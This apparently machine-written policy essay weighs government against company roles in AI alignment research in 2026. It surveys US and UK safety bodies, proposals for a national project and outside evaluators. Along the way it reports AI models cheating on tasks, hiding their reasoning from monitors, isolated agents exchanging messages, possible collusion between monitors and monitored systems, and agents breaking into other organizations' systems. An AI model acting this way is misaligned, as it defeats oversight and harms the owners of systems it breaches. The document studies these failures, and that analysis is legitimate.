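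The same study also counts against the strongest form of the premise, because Shone and Dunlap exposed the weakness without a complete theory of how models work. One convincing counterexample is enough to reject a method, but to approve one, officials must show that no counterexample exists, which requires a theory. Officials in 2026 could therefore identify some bad solutions but would have trouble certifying a good one.

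### Evidence from experiments and weaker systems

One reply to Soares is that researchers can now study alignment by experiment. They have plenty of misbehaving systems to examine, including some of their own. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that its models took during evaluations and internal use. Researchers can also train a model to have a known fault and ask someone else to find it. An outsider can score this exercise because the people who planted the fault know the answer. On one such benchmark, AI agents that used the translation tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the faulty model's training data.

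A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, and good results on current models do not settle whether the fourth premise is true. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but remained very worried about future ones.

A related reply is that each generation of AI provides evidence about the next. Carlsmith (2025) bases a plan on this idea in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Developers would first make a system follow instructions in situations where it could do no serious harm, and check that it was not pretending. They would then study how its behavior carries over from one safe situation to another, until they could predict this well enough to trust the system on what Carlsmith calls "dangerous inputs", where going rogue could succeed. Carlsmith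 accepts that developers cannot rehearse this last step, and aims to make it a smaller step from the situations they have already tested.

A safety method would have only a short record of past steps. If it had carried over successfully through five generations of models, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of failing at the next step would be 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent, by the calculation used earlier for nuclear weapons. That bound also assumes that the next step is like the previous ones, which was not true of the step up to a full-size reactor at Hanford.

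Cheating has fallen in some of the newest models, but reading their written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer who validated a monitor on the older model would have overestimated how well it worked on the newer one. The reply is therefore most convincing if capabilities grow in small steps and someone repeats the checks at each one. A government could require that, but it would slow developers down.

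### Outside experts

Officials can make good decisions about a subject without understanding it. Vannevar Bush, for example, had other physicists check the British report on the atomic bomb. Experts can also reach useful conclusions about today's models, as METR did when it tentatively agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because their capabilities were limited. That reason will become weaker as models become more capable.

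Advice is harder to use when experts disagree about fundamentals. An official who asked whether interpretability will soon explain how models work would get different answers from Cammarata and Anthropic's team, and would have no independent way to choose between them.

A government could get more from its advisers by asking for predictions. Before a developer trains its next model, rival teams could write down how often they expect it to cheat, recognize a test or evade a particular monitor, and an agency could compare these forecasts with what happens. Officials could then see which teams understood the systems best without having to follow the teams' theories. This would bring the field closer to the conditions under which Soares thought officials might cope. But officials would still have to judge the first high-stakes use by the teams' record in safer situations.

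### AI systems as checkers

AI helps most with checking when the result does not depend on trusting the AI. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a simple piece of software checks every step, so it does not matter who or what wrote the proof. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists work on how language models are making this feasible for much larger programs. A state program could use formal verification for the software that isolates an AI system from the internet, which is a pressing need after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the method requires a precise specification, and nobody has written one for an AI system that pursues what its users intend.

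More ambitious plans rely on the AI's judgment. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* describes a plan in which weaker AI systems help researchers align stronger ones. Other AI systems try to interpret these assistants and monitor them for signs of deception, and further systems monitor those. At each increase in capability, people decide whether the next generation is safe to run.

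How many attacks such a scheme misses depends on whether the monitors make the same mistakes. If each of two monitors misses one attack in ten and their mistakes are independent, both miss one in 100. If the second misses half of the attacks that get past the first, both miss one in 20. Models from the same developer share much of their training, so their mistakes are probably related, as with the Shuttle's four identical copies of its flight program. The monitors might also cooperate with the systems they are supposed to monitor. The agents in the July incident were meant to be isolated from each other, yet they found a way to exchange messages.

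Using monitors from a different developer would reduce the shared mistakes. An agency could also measure the overlap by having people plant attacks and recording which ones both monitors miss. The result would be reliable only for the kinds of attack people thought to plant.

### Which tasks a government could order today

Alignment includes tasks of all Wilson's kinds. The table sorts some of them by whether an official could now write down what is required and have an outsider check it:

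| Task | Checkable today? | Evidence an official could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce cheating on a defined set of tasks | Yes | Results on similar tasks that the developer has not seen |
| Build a monitor that catches planted attacks | Yes | Share of attacks caught and number of false alarms |
| Prove that isolation software meets its specification | Yes | A proof that a computer can check |
| Keep penalties away from written reasoning | Yes | Training code and records |
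| Remove hazardous knowledge from a model | Partly | Failed attempts by outsiders to recover it |
| Detect misbehavior that a model does not mention | Partly | Success at finding planted faults |
| Show that a model has no harmful goals | No | No accepted measure exists |
| Show that good behavior would survive a real chance to take power | No | No safe test reproduces the situation |
| Explain completely how a model produces its behavior | No | No agreed standard for a complete explanation |

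The checkable tasks are worth doing, and several would reduce the risk of another incident like the one in July. They also suit a state program with a deadline, because a contractor can promise a proof or a detection rate by a given month. Tasks in the "partly" rows need more caution. Outsiders may fail to recover hazardous knowledge because it is gone or because they did not try hard enough, so an agency should pay them for succeeding and publish how much effort they made.

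Officials can't order the last three results in the same way, because they couldn't recognize success if a contractor delivered it. They can pay for research that might make such results checkable, but they have no sound basis for setting a delivery date. Wilson's warning applies to a program that contains both kinds of task. Managers who have to show progress every month will move people toward work with countable results, and they could report falling cheating rates for years without progress on the hardest questions. A government could guard against this by reserving part of the budget for those questions and having outside researchers judge the work that has no delivery date.

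## What governments now have for AI safety work

A government that wanted to order one of the checkable tasks today would need an office whose staff could tell a good result from a bad one. The United States and Britain each have an office that tests advanced AI models, though neither office can stop a company from releasing one. The British office has about eight times the American one's budget, still publishes its conclusions, and also does alignment research.

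### The American testing center

The American office, a small division of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

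CAISSI gets $10 million a year. If an experienced researcher costs $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, the budget covers 40 researchers and leaves nothing for computing. The group that wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software spent three and a half times as much per year on one program in the 1990s.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason. Since then the head of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has filled in as acting director. (The Navy's director of nuclear propulsion, by contrast, has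 an eight-year term.)

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Members of Congress began asking why in August. More recently, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously, the center's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

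Critics of the new arrangement worry that political staff could alter or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. The arrangement probably isn't why the center stopped publishing its tests, since Congress was already asking about the lack of publications months before the Associated Press described the arrangement as recent. But without published tests, it is hard for outsiders to check whether the results have become more favorable to companies since the White House became involved.

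The same story compares the center with the US agency for car safety, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated the day after Trump's order, describes the agency's work in the field as research, testing, guidelines and standards. NIST's guidelines are voluntary, however, so CAISSI can test a model but can't require a developer to fix it. Because its reports have stopped, it can't warn the public either.

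### Classified tests under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives national security agencies the main role in testing new models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. The agencies build classified tests of a model's skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold for this skill and decides which models reach it. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before they release the models to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public gets the models later.

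The Federation objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, and that nobody outside has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. The US Navy separates these jobs for its submarines, so the office that checks compliance does not set the requirements. Combining them is riskier when the standard and the results are both secret, because an agency could lower its threshold or overlook a bad result without outsiders being able to tell.

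The NSA does not sell AI models, so it lacks the motive that led Shuttle managers to waive their own requirements. But it gathers intelligence partly by breaking into foreign computers, and a model that finds weaknesses in software would help it do so. Its staff might therefore judge a dangerous model mainly by how useful it is.

The Federation proposes that NIST publish the qualifications a company needs to become a trusted partner, because the order gives none. It also proposes that the Defense Department choose nonprofit research centers that already work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the testing standards. These centers have cleared staff and secure buildings, and take no money from AI developers. But their independence is limited because the Defense Department pays them and the NSA is part of that department. They would be better placed to find a technical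 error in a test than to tell the NSA's director that a threshold was too lenient.

Another layer of review would also take time, and the government has only 30 days. The Food and Drug Administration normally allows six months to review a priority drug, or one to two months under a program it launched in 2025, and the trials are finished before the review begins. AI tests are quicker because an agency can run thousands of copies of a model at once, but 30 days still leaves little time to investigate a strange result. The research centers could save those days by assessing the tests before any model arrives.

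The order covers a model's capabilities but not its alignment, which concerns what the model tries to do. A model could fall below the NSA's threshold and still tamper with its own tests, or exceed the threshold while reliably following instructions. Capability tests are still useful to a safety program because they indicate how much damage a misaligned model could cause. They are also easier to write than alignment tests, which may be why governments began with them.

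### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the director of the office that manages federal employment. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff and has 120 days to report, so its findings should arrive early in 2027.

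None of these six people has worked as an AI researcher, but a body that coordinates other agencies may not need researchers if its members know whom to ask. The employment director could be especially useful, because federal rules on pay and hiring are part of why agencies struggle to recruit AI specialists. But the group's announced purpose is to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, which makes safety a limit on another goal, as it was for the Shuttle. The White House has asked a different group, the President's council of science advisers, to report on the risks.

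A few days before Trump announced the task force, executives of the leading AI companies met him at the White House. He said they had signed a voluntary agreement that amounted to "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies complied.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute spends roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's budget. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That is a large team for this field but small compared with older safety programs. In 2003, Naval Reactors had about 300 engineers at its headquarters alone, responsible for a technology the Navy had used for half a century.

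Ministers use the institute's results. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) drew on the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model to warn that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare skills.

The institute has also given the government unwelcome news about alignment. On November 29, its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The prime minister's office published the four-page letter on GOV.UK the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

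In this case, the people who understood the problem wrote directly to the head of government, and the public could read what they wrote. NASA's engineers never managed this during Columbia's last flight, when their doubts got only three minutes in a meeting and were then left out of its written record. On the day of publication, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G-20 countries to reach a deal in 2027.

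The letter called for an international agreement and did not require Burnham to delay anything, which made it easier to welcome than a warning that would stop an imminent launch. His response is therefore weak evidence of what a British government would do if the institute advised against releasing a particular model.

### The Alignment Project

Besides doing its own research, the AI Security Institute runs *The Alignment Project*, the largest public fund for alignment. More than 800 teams applied for the £27 million in the first round, and about one in 13 succeeded, receiving grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund also offers researchers computing power and help from the institute's alignment team. The computing power addresses a common weakness of academic grants, since university groups can rarely afford to run experiments on large models.

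Judging by the number of applicants, a shortage of interested researchers probably didn't limit the fund. Some rejected applications were presumably weak, so the number of applicants isn't a measure of how many good projects went unfunded. The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who moves into alignment on a short grant and then finds no second round may have to leave the field.

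The fund gets money from companies as well as governments. Contributors include Canada's AI safety institute, its Australian counterpart, two British research agencies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Company money lets the fund support more projects. It also means that the British institute tests models made by some of the companies that help pay for its grants.

A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware. That is about 60 times what the Alignment Project awarded.

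### Access that companies can withdraw

The same minister said the institute had been one of a handful of organizations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three months later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The leader of the Liberal Democrats then raised the matter with Burnham in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

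British law did not oblige Anthropic to share either model. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, because a company could respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. Nobody has shown that the institute softened a finding for this reason, and its letter to Burnham criticized the state of the field. But a harsh report naming one company's product would be a greater risk to the institute's access than criticism of the whole field.

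After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a member of the House of Commons asked the government, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering new legal requirements. Parliament has also had difficulty questioning the institute. On September 7 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, that it had asked for a meeting in July and had waited almost two months for confirmation.

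### The people who left

The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has set up a nonprofit called Resolution to do alignment research outside government. He founded it with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, both from the institute's alignment team, and four people from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. More of the institute's alignment researchers are joining them. Resolution, which first launched as Sequent, has its main office in Berkeley, California, and its research directors report to Irving. The launch announcement still listed Irving as the institute's chief scientist, so he may have kept the post for a time.

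This is a serious loss for the institute, because the alignment team ran the Alignment Project as well as doing its own research. The departures may also be one reason the institute doesn't plan another round this year, though a shortage of money would explain that equally well.

Resolution works on the part of alignment that officials would find hardest to order. Its researchers want reasons to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that good behavior in tests will carry over to situations nobody can test. One approach is to prove that a training method makes unsafe behavior acceptably unlikely, given enough data and training time. Such a proof would rest on assumptions about how the system learns, and Resolution does not expect real neural networks to satisfy them strictly, so it plans to combine proofs with experiments. It also plans to pursue several approaches at once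 because any of them could fail.

The founders say they did not join an AI company because they might find only obstacles, and they think they could more easily speak out about them from outside. They also believe that the companies' safety teams have settled on too few approaches. They don't explain why a government institute could not house the work, but their plans suggest some possible reasons. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years, salaries well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, and large amounts of computing power for AI systems that would do part of the research.

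Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the donor, a philanthropic organization, confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution will receive $108 million, and up to $52 million more depending on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The guaranteed $108 million is about three times the Alignment Project's first round and nearly 11 times CAISSI's annual budget.

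Leaving government also makes it harder to get access to the most capable models. These may stay inside their developers' systems for months, and Resolution expects companies to refuse to share them with an outside group that lacks strong security. In some cases a company may not be free to decide who gets access. A state laboratory has a better claim to access, even if the British institute's claim is only informal.

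Another person who left, Matt Clifford, went directly to a developer. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, one of the public bodies that fund the Alignment Project. He resigned after accepting a job at Anthropic, and the head of a parliamentary committee said that questions about a conflict of interest remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

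People also move in the other direction. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute, which would have been much weaker without recruits like him. The government can still benefit from Resolution's research, because the nonprofit intends to publish most of it openly. But it can no longer decide what these researchers work on, and it has lost some of the people it would have asked whether the results were sound. It has kept ties with others. In September it made Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI taskforce, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.

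### The European Union and China

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that the American and British offices lack. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand information from developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, evaluate the models, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

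The AI Office is weaker in expertise. Its staff of about 125 in 2025 included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and they had a long, complicated law to put into effect. That year the office offered contractors about €9 million to develop tests for several dangers, including loss of human control over AI. Contractors can supply skills the office lacks, but its own staff still have to judge whether a test is any good before fining a company for failing it.

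China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025, represents the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes. It is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its members do most of the technical work in their own laboratories. The Shanghai laboratory studies alignment and tests leading models for dangerous abilities. It also builds models, so its safety researchers work alongside colleagues who are trying to make models more capable.

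China requires companies to test many chatbots before offering them to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, a developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. Unacceptable answers are mostly those with prohibited content, such as politically forbidden statements, discrimination and false information. The other governments have no such clear numerical limit that an inspector can check. But a system that hides how it cheats on a programming task could still pass, and a 10 percent failure rate would be far too high for any behavior that could cause a disaster.

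### Which bodies do alignment research

Most of these bodies do no alignment research of their own:

| Body | Role in alignment research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Does it and funds it | Tests models, advises ministers |
| Canadian and Australian safety institutes | Help fund the Alignment Project | Test models and advise their governments |
| CAISSI | None of any size | Tests models, writes voluntary guidelines |
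| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | None | Tests models' hacking ability |
| Super Intelligence Force | None | Coordinates federal policy |
| EU AI Office | None of any size | Enforces the AI Act, pays for tests |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Does it | Builds and tests models |

Testing and alignment research need some of the same people, so an office that only tests could expand into research. CAISSI would first have to appoint a director and resume its reports. Even the British institute is far smaller than the national projects some people propose, and it must now rebuild the team that knew the most about alignment.

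## Government or companies: the arguments compared

If governments leave alignment to companies, people whose employers are competing to release products will do the work. A state program might be better even with some of NASA's faults, and a mixture of state and company work might be better than either alone.

### Research that companies won't pay for

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) proposes that the US government pay to train AI models with no obvious commercial value. Some would be more powerful than any model a company could yet run at a profit, so that researchers could study the dangers years early. Researchers would deliberately train others to misbehave, or to be easier to understand even if they performed somewhat worse. A company has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that is easier to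 study but worse than its rivals' products.

Hammond put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money and the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at no more than $200 million. By these figures, the Manhattan Project cost at least 120 times as much.

Companies would still do much of the work. They could continue low-risk research freely. To build models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept safety tests and outside audits. They could do the riskiest training only under official supervision, in government data centers with no connection to outside networks.

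The argument is convincing for models that are easier to understand, because everyone would benefit from them and no company could sell them. It is less convincing for very powerful models, since the state would then be the first to build the systems people fear. Hammond accepted that this might produce a superintelligence and preferred to find out "under controlled conditions". His preference assumes the controls would hold against a system more capable than any people had handled.

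### The prediction that the state will take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. This was more a prediction than a proposal. He expected the project to be closer to the Defense Department's contracts with Boeing than to outright nationalization.

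Aschenbrenner thought that no startup could protect its models from Chinese spies without help from US intelligence agencies. He also argued that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies might race through the most dangerous stage of development. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security case more strongly, saying that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. It also warns that a secure national project would not be easy to set up.

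Security is a good reason for the government to help guard AI models, but it doesn't follow that officials should direct alignment research, since an intelligence agency can protect a laboratory without choosing its experiments.

Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would be competent. In *Situational Awareness*, he called the project's competence perhaps the most important thing still undecided and complained that hardly anyone was working on it. He also had a financial interest in the subject. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. Such a fund could benefit from a national project that bought enormous numbers of chips.

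A reply titled *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that governments have developed most military technologies without a Manhattan Project. It asks which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. The software that companies build around AI models is a poor candidate, because a few engineers at one startup made an effective version in a few months.

By early December 2026 the US government had a task force and a voluntary agreement with the companies, but no AGI project. The date by which Aschenbrenner predicted one has not yet passed.

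### Whether one project could slow down

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, argues that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was outpacing it.

Suppose three American companies are two months apart and the nearest foreign developer is nine months behind the leader. The leading company can pause for two months before it loses first place, while a project that merged all three could pause for nine. Pooling chips and researchers could also lengthen the nine-month lead, but a rival government that felt threatened might speed up its own work and shorten it. If spies stole the project's models, the lead could disappear.

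A program that has room to pause won't necessarily do so. NASA had no American competitor when it launched Challenger, and the pressure to launch came from its own promises to Congress and its customers. Competition can even make caution easier. When NASA doubted that Boeing's Starliner was safe, it could bring the astronauts home in SpaceX's capsule instead.

Companies can also slow down to some extent. Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing a stage of training to improve safety after a series of incidents. These are the companies' own reports, and neither company permanently gave up a product to a competitor. Still, the reports are evidence against the claim that rivals can never pause.

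### Objections to a national project

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared a US national project with other ways the world might handle advanced AI. Their ratings are their own judgments, not calculations:

| Risk | US national project | Companies with light regulation | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High | Low |
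| Misuse | Low | High | Low |
| War | High | Medium | Low |
| Lasting bad government or values | High | Medium | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high whether the government or companies build the AI, so their objection to a national project doesn't support leaving the work to companies. Compared with company development, a national project carries a lower risk of misuse because fewer people could get hold of the models. It carries a higher risk of war because rivals might see it as a bid for dominance, and a higher risk of lasting bad government because a few officials would control so much. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to halt development together, but they concede that this would be difficult.

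Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to political control in any form, including partial ownership. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that a government with a stake in AI companies would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop. He is responding to proposals for public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, and Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks about acquiring shares.

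Competition helps companies discover what customers will pay for, but it is less useful for finding out whether a model has hidden goals, because customers can't tell either. Thierer's worry about politics is harder to dismiss. The US government fired one director of its AI testing center within days, and the same could happen in a larger program.

Ackerman distrusts the companies' owners, much as Thierer distrusts officials, because the public can't see what they are doing. He attacks a draft bill, promoted by Anthropic, that would have regulators block a model's release only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He unfairly describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people, since a threshold for blocking a release in advance does not make smaller harms legal. But his example shows why people might not want a company to help write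 the standard by which officials judge it.

Rebecca Gibbons questions the nuclear comparison behind much of the case for a national project. Aschenbrenner cites the government's control of nuclear weapons as a proven chain of command, but a US president can order a launch alone. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility, whether that person is a president or the head of an AI company. But it is misleading about how the harm happens, because a nuclear launch is one decision with immediate effects, whereas a released model can do damage much later, when people use it maliciously. A government that controlled only the release decision would therefore control only part of the risk.

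In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), two people who have worked for the US government propose modeling a national program on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power, lose the public's trust and encourage a race with China. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, which would be about $100 billion a year today.

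A public program would give outsiders more chances to notice mistakes, although Apollo was not always open. NASA did not tell Congress about a harsh review of the company that built its capsule. A public program would also be harder to protect from spies. In Chessen and Martell's plan, research on safety and security is one of seven aims, along with producing more energy and helping small businesses use AI, so safety would have to compete with the others for money and attention.

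### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralize AI development. She asks what would make such a project less dangerous and proposes seven features. Earlier programs had versions of most of them:

| Proposed feature | Closest earlier example | How it fared under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent reporting and protected dissent | Naval Reactors' letters and written dissents | Lasted for decades; NASA's informal channels failed |
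| Power to pause, and proof of safety before each step | SUBSAFE certification | Held; a NASA manager waived his own launch constraint six times |
| Expert board with binding powers | The Navy's technical authority for submarines | Held, in a mature field |
| Internal audit and separate estimates of risk | SUBSAFE audits; NASA's safety office | Audits caught slipping discipline but missed 32 years of fraud; NASA's estimate for foam was too optimistic |
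| Intelligence on rivals and plans for crises | US intelligence on Germany's atomic bomb work | Accurate by late 1944, but the Manhattan Project carried on |
| Technology to verify a treaty | US-Soviet test of seismic monitoring, 1988 | Took place 14 years after the treaty it was meant to support |
| Limits on research done by AI | None | Untested |

**Reporting.** Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster reporting would not have saved Challenger, however, because Marshall's managers telephoned the head of the Shuttle program the night before launch and didn't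 mention the O-rings.

Her proposal for dissent addresses that problem better. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees on a technical matter can take the case to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and appeal its decision. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a representative speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Rodney Rocha, who never sent his email about Columbia, might have used such a process, but it would have needed to produce an answer within days.

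**Pausing.** Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, but a pause longer than about an hour would need approval from someone more senior. If 500 people had this power and each used it needlessly once in five years, there would be about 100 needless pauses a year. At an hour each, they would take up about 1 percent of the year, which is a small loss for the added safety.

Longer pauses are the main difficulty. Before each new stage, the teams would have to convince the board that it was safe to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full case for this with models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Her design is most likely to fail at this point, because a project that the government created to win a race would be under great pressure to waive a requirement that nobody could meet. The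 Navy keeps exceptions rare by writing requirements that its builders can meet, while NASA had waived its requirements for most of the Shuttle's critical parts.

Congress would give a board of civilian experts the power to refuse large training runs and some uses of a new model. The closest equivalent in the nuclear weapons program, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, is weaker because it can make the Energy Department respond to its advice but not follow it. That board did not stop workers at Los Alamos from packing nuclear waste in wheat-based cat litter, so expert oversight would not catch every mistake. Choosing members would also be harder for an AI board, since most of the 111 AI experts in one survey had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

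**Research by AI.** The last feature has no precedent in earlier programs. If AI made research 30 times as fast, people might have 30 times as much work to check, and without more reviewers, each result would get a thirtieth of the time. Patent examiners granted noticeably more applications when their time to review each one was only halved. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a hard limit on the speed-up, but a project's leaders would be tempted to raise it if they feared a foreign rival.

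### The companies' record

Companies already face the problem of AI-assisted research, and their record can be compared with the state's. Anthropic, for example, publishes assessments of how dangerous its own models are. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into claims that a reviewer can examine separately, including that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

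In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

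The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither.

METR had similar doubts about the evidence on AI that automates research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. One weakness was Anthropic's reliance on a survey of 16 staff. By November METR had also reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

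Anthropic may therefore be right about the risk without having good enough evidence. Shuttle managers were in a similar position each time a flight with damaged O-rings returned safely. Unlike them, Anthropic let outsiders publish criticism while there was still time to act on it.

The companies have also had serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems because of a mistake in the test setup. Anthropic found three of them in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in records the first search had missed, after it began assembling transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found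 no others as serious.

This shows poor control over tests but also a willingness to look for bad news and publish it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported unsanctioned behavior by an Anthropic model during its own tests, so moving the work to a government lab would not by itself prevent such incidents.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team much of the access its own employees have. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators should own no shares in the company they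 assess and should not depend on it financially.

In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. AI developers are also potential customers for Goodfire's tools.

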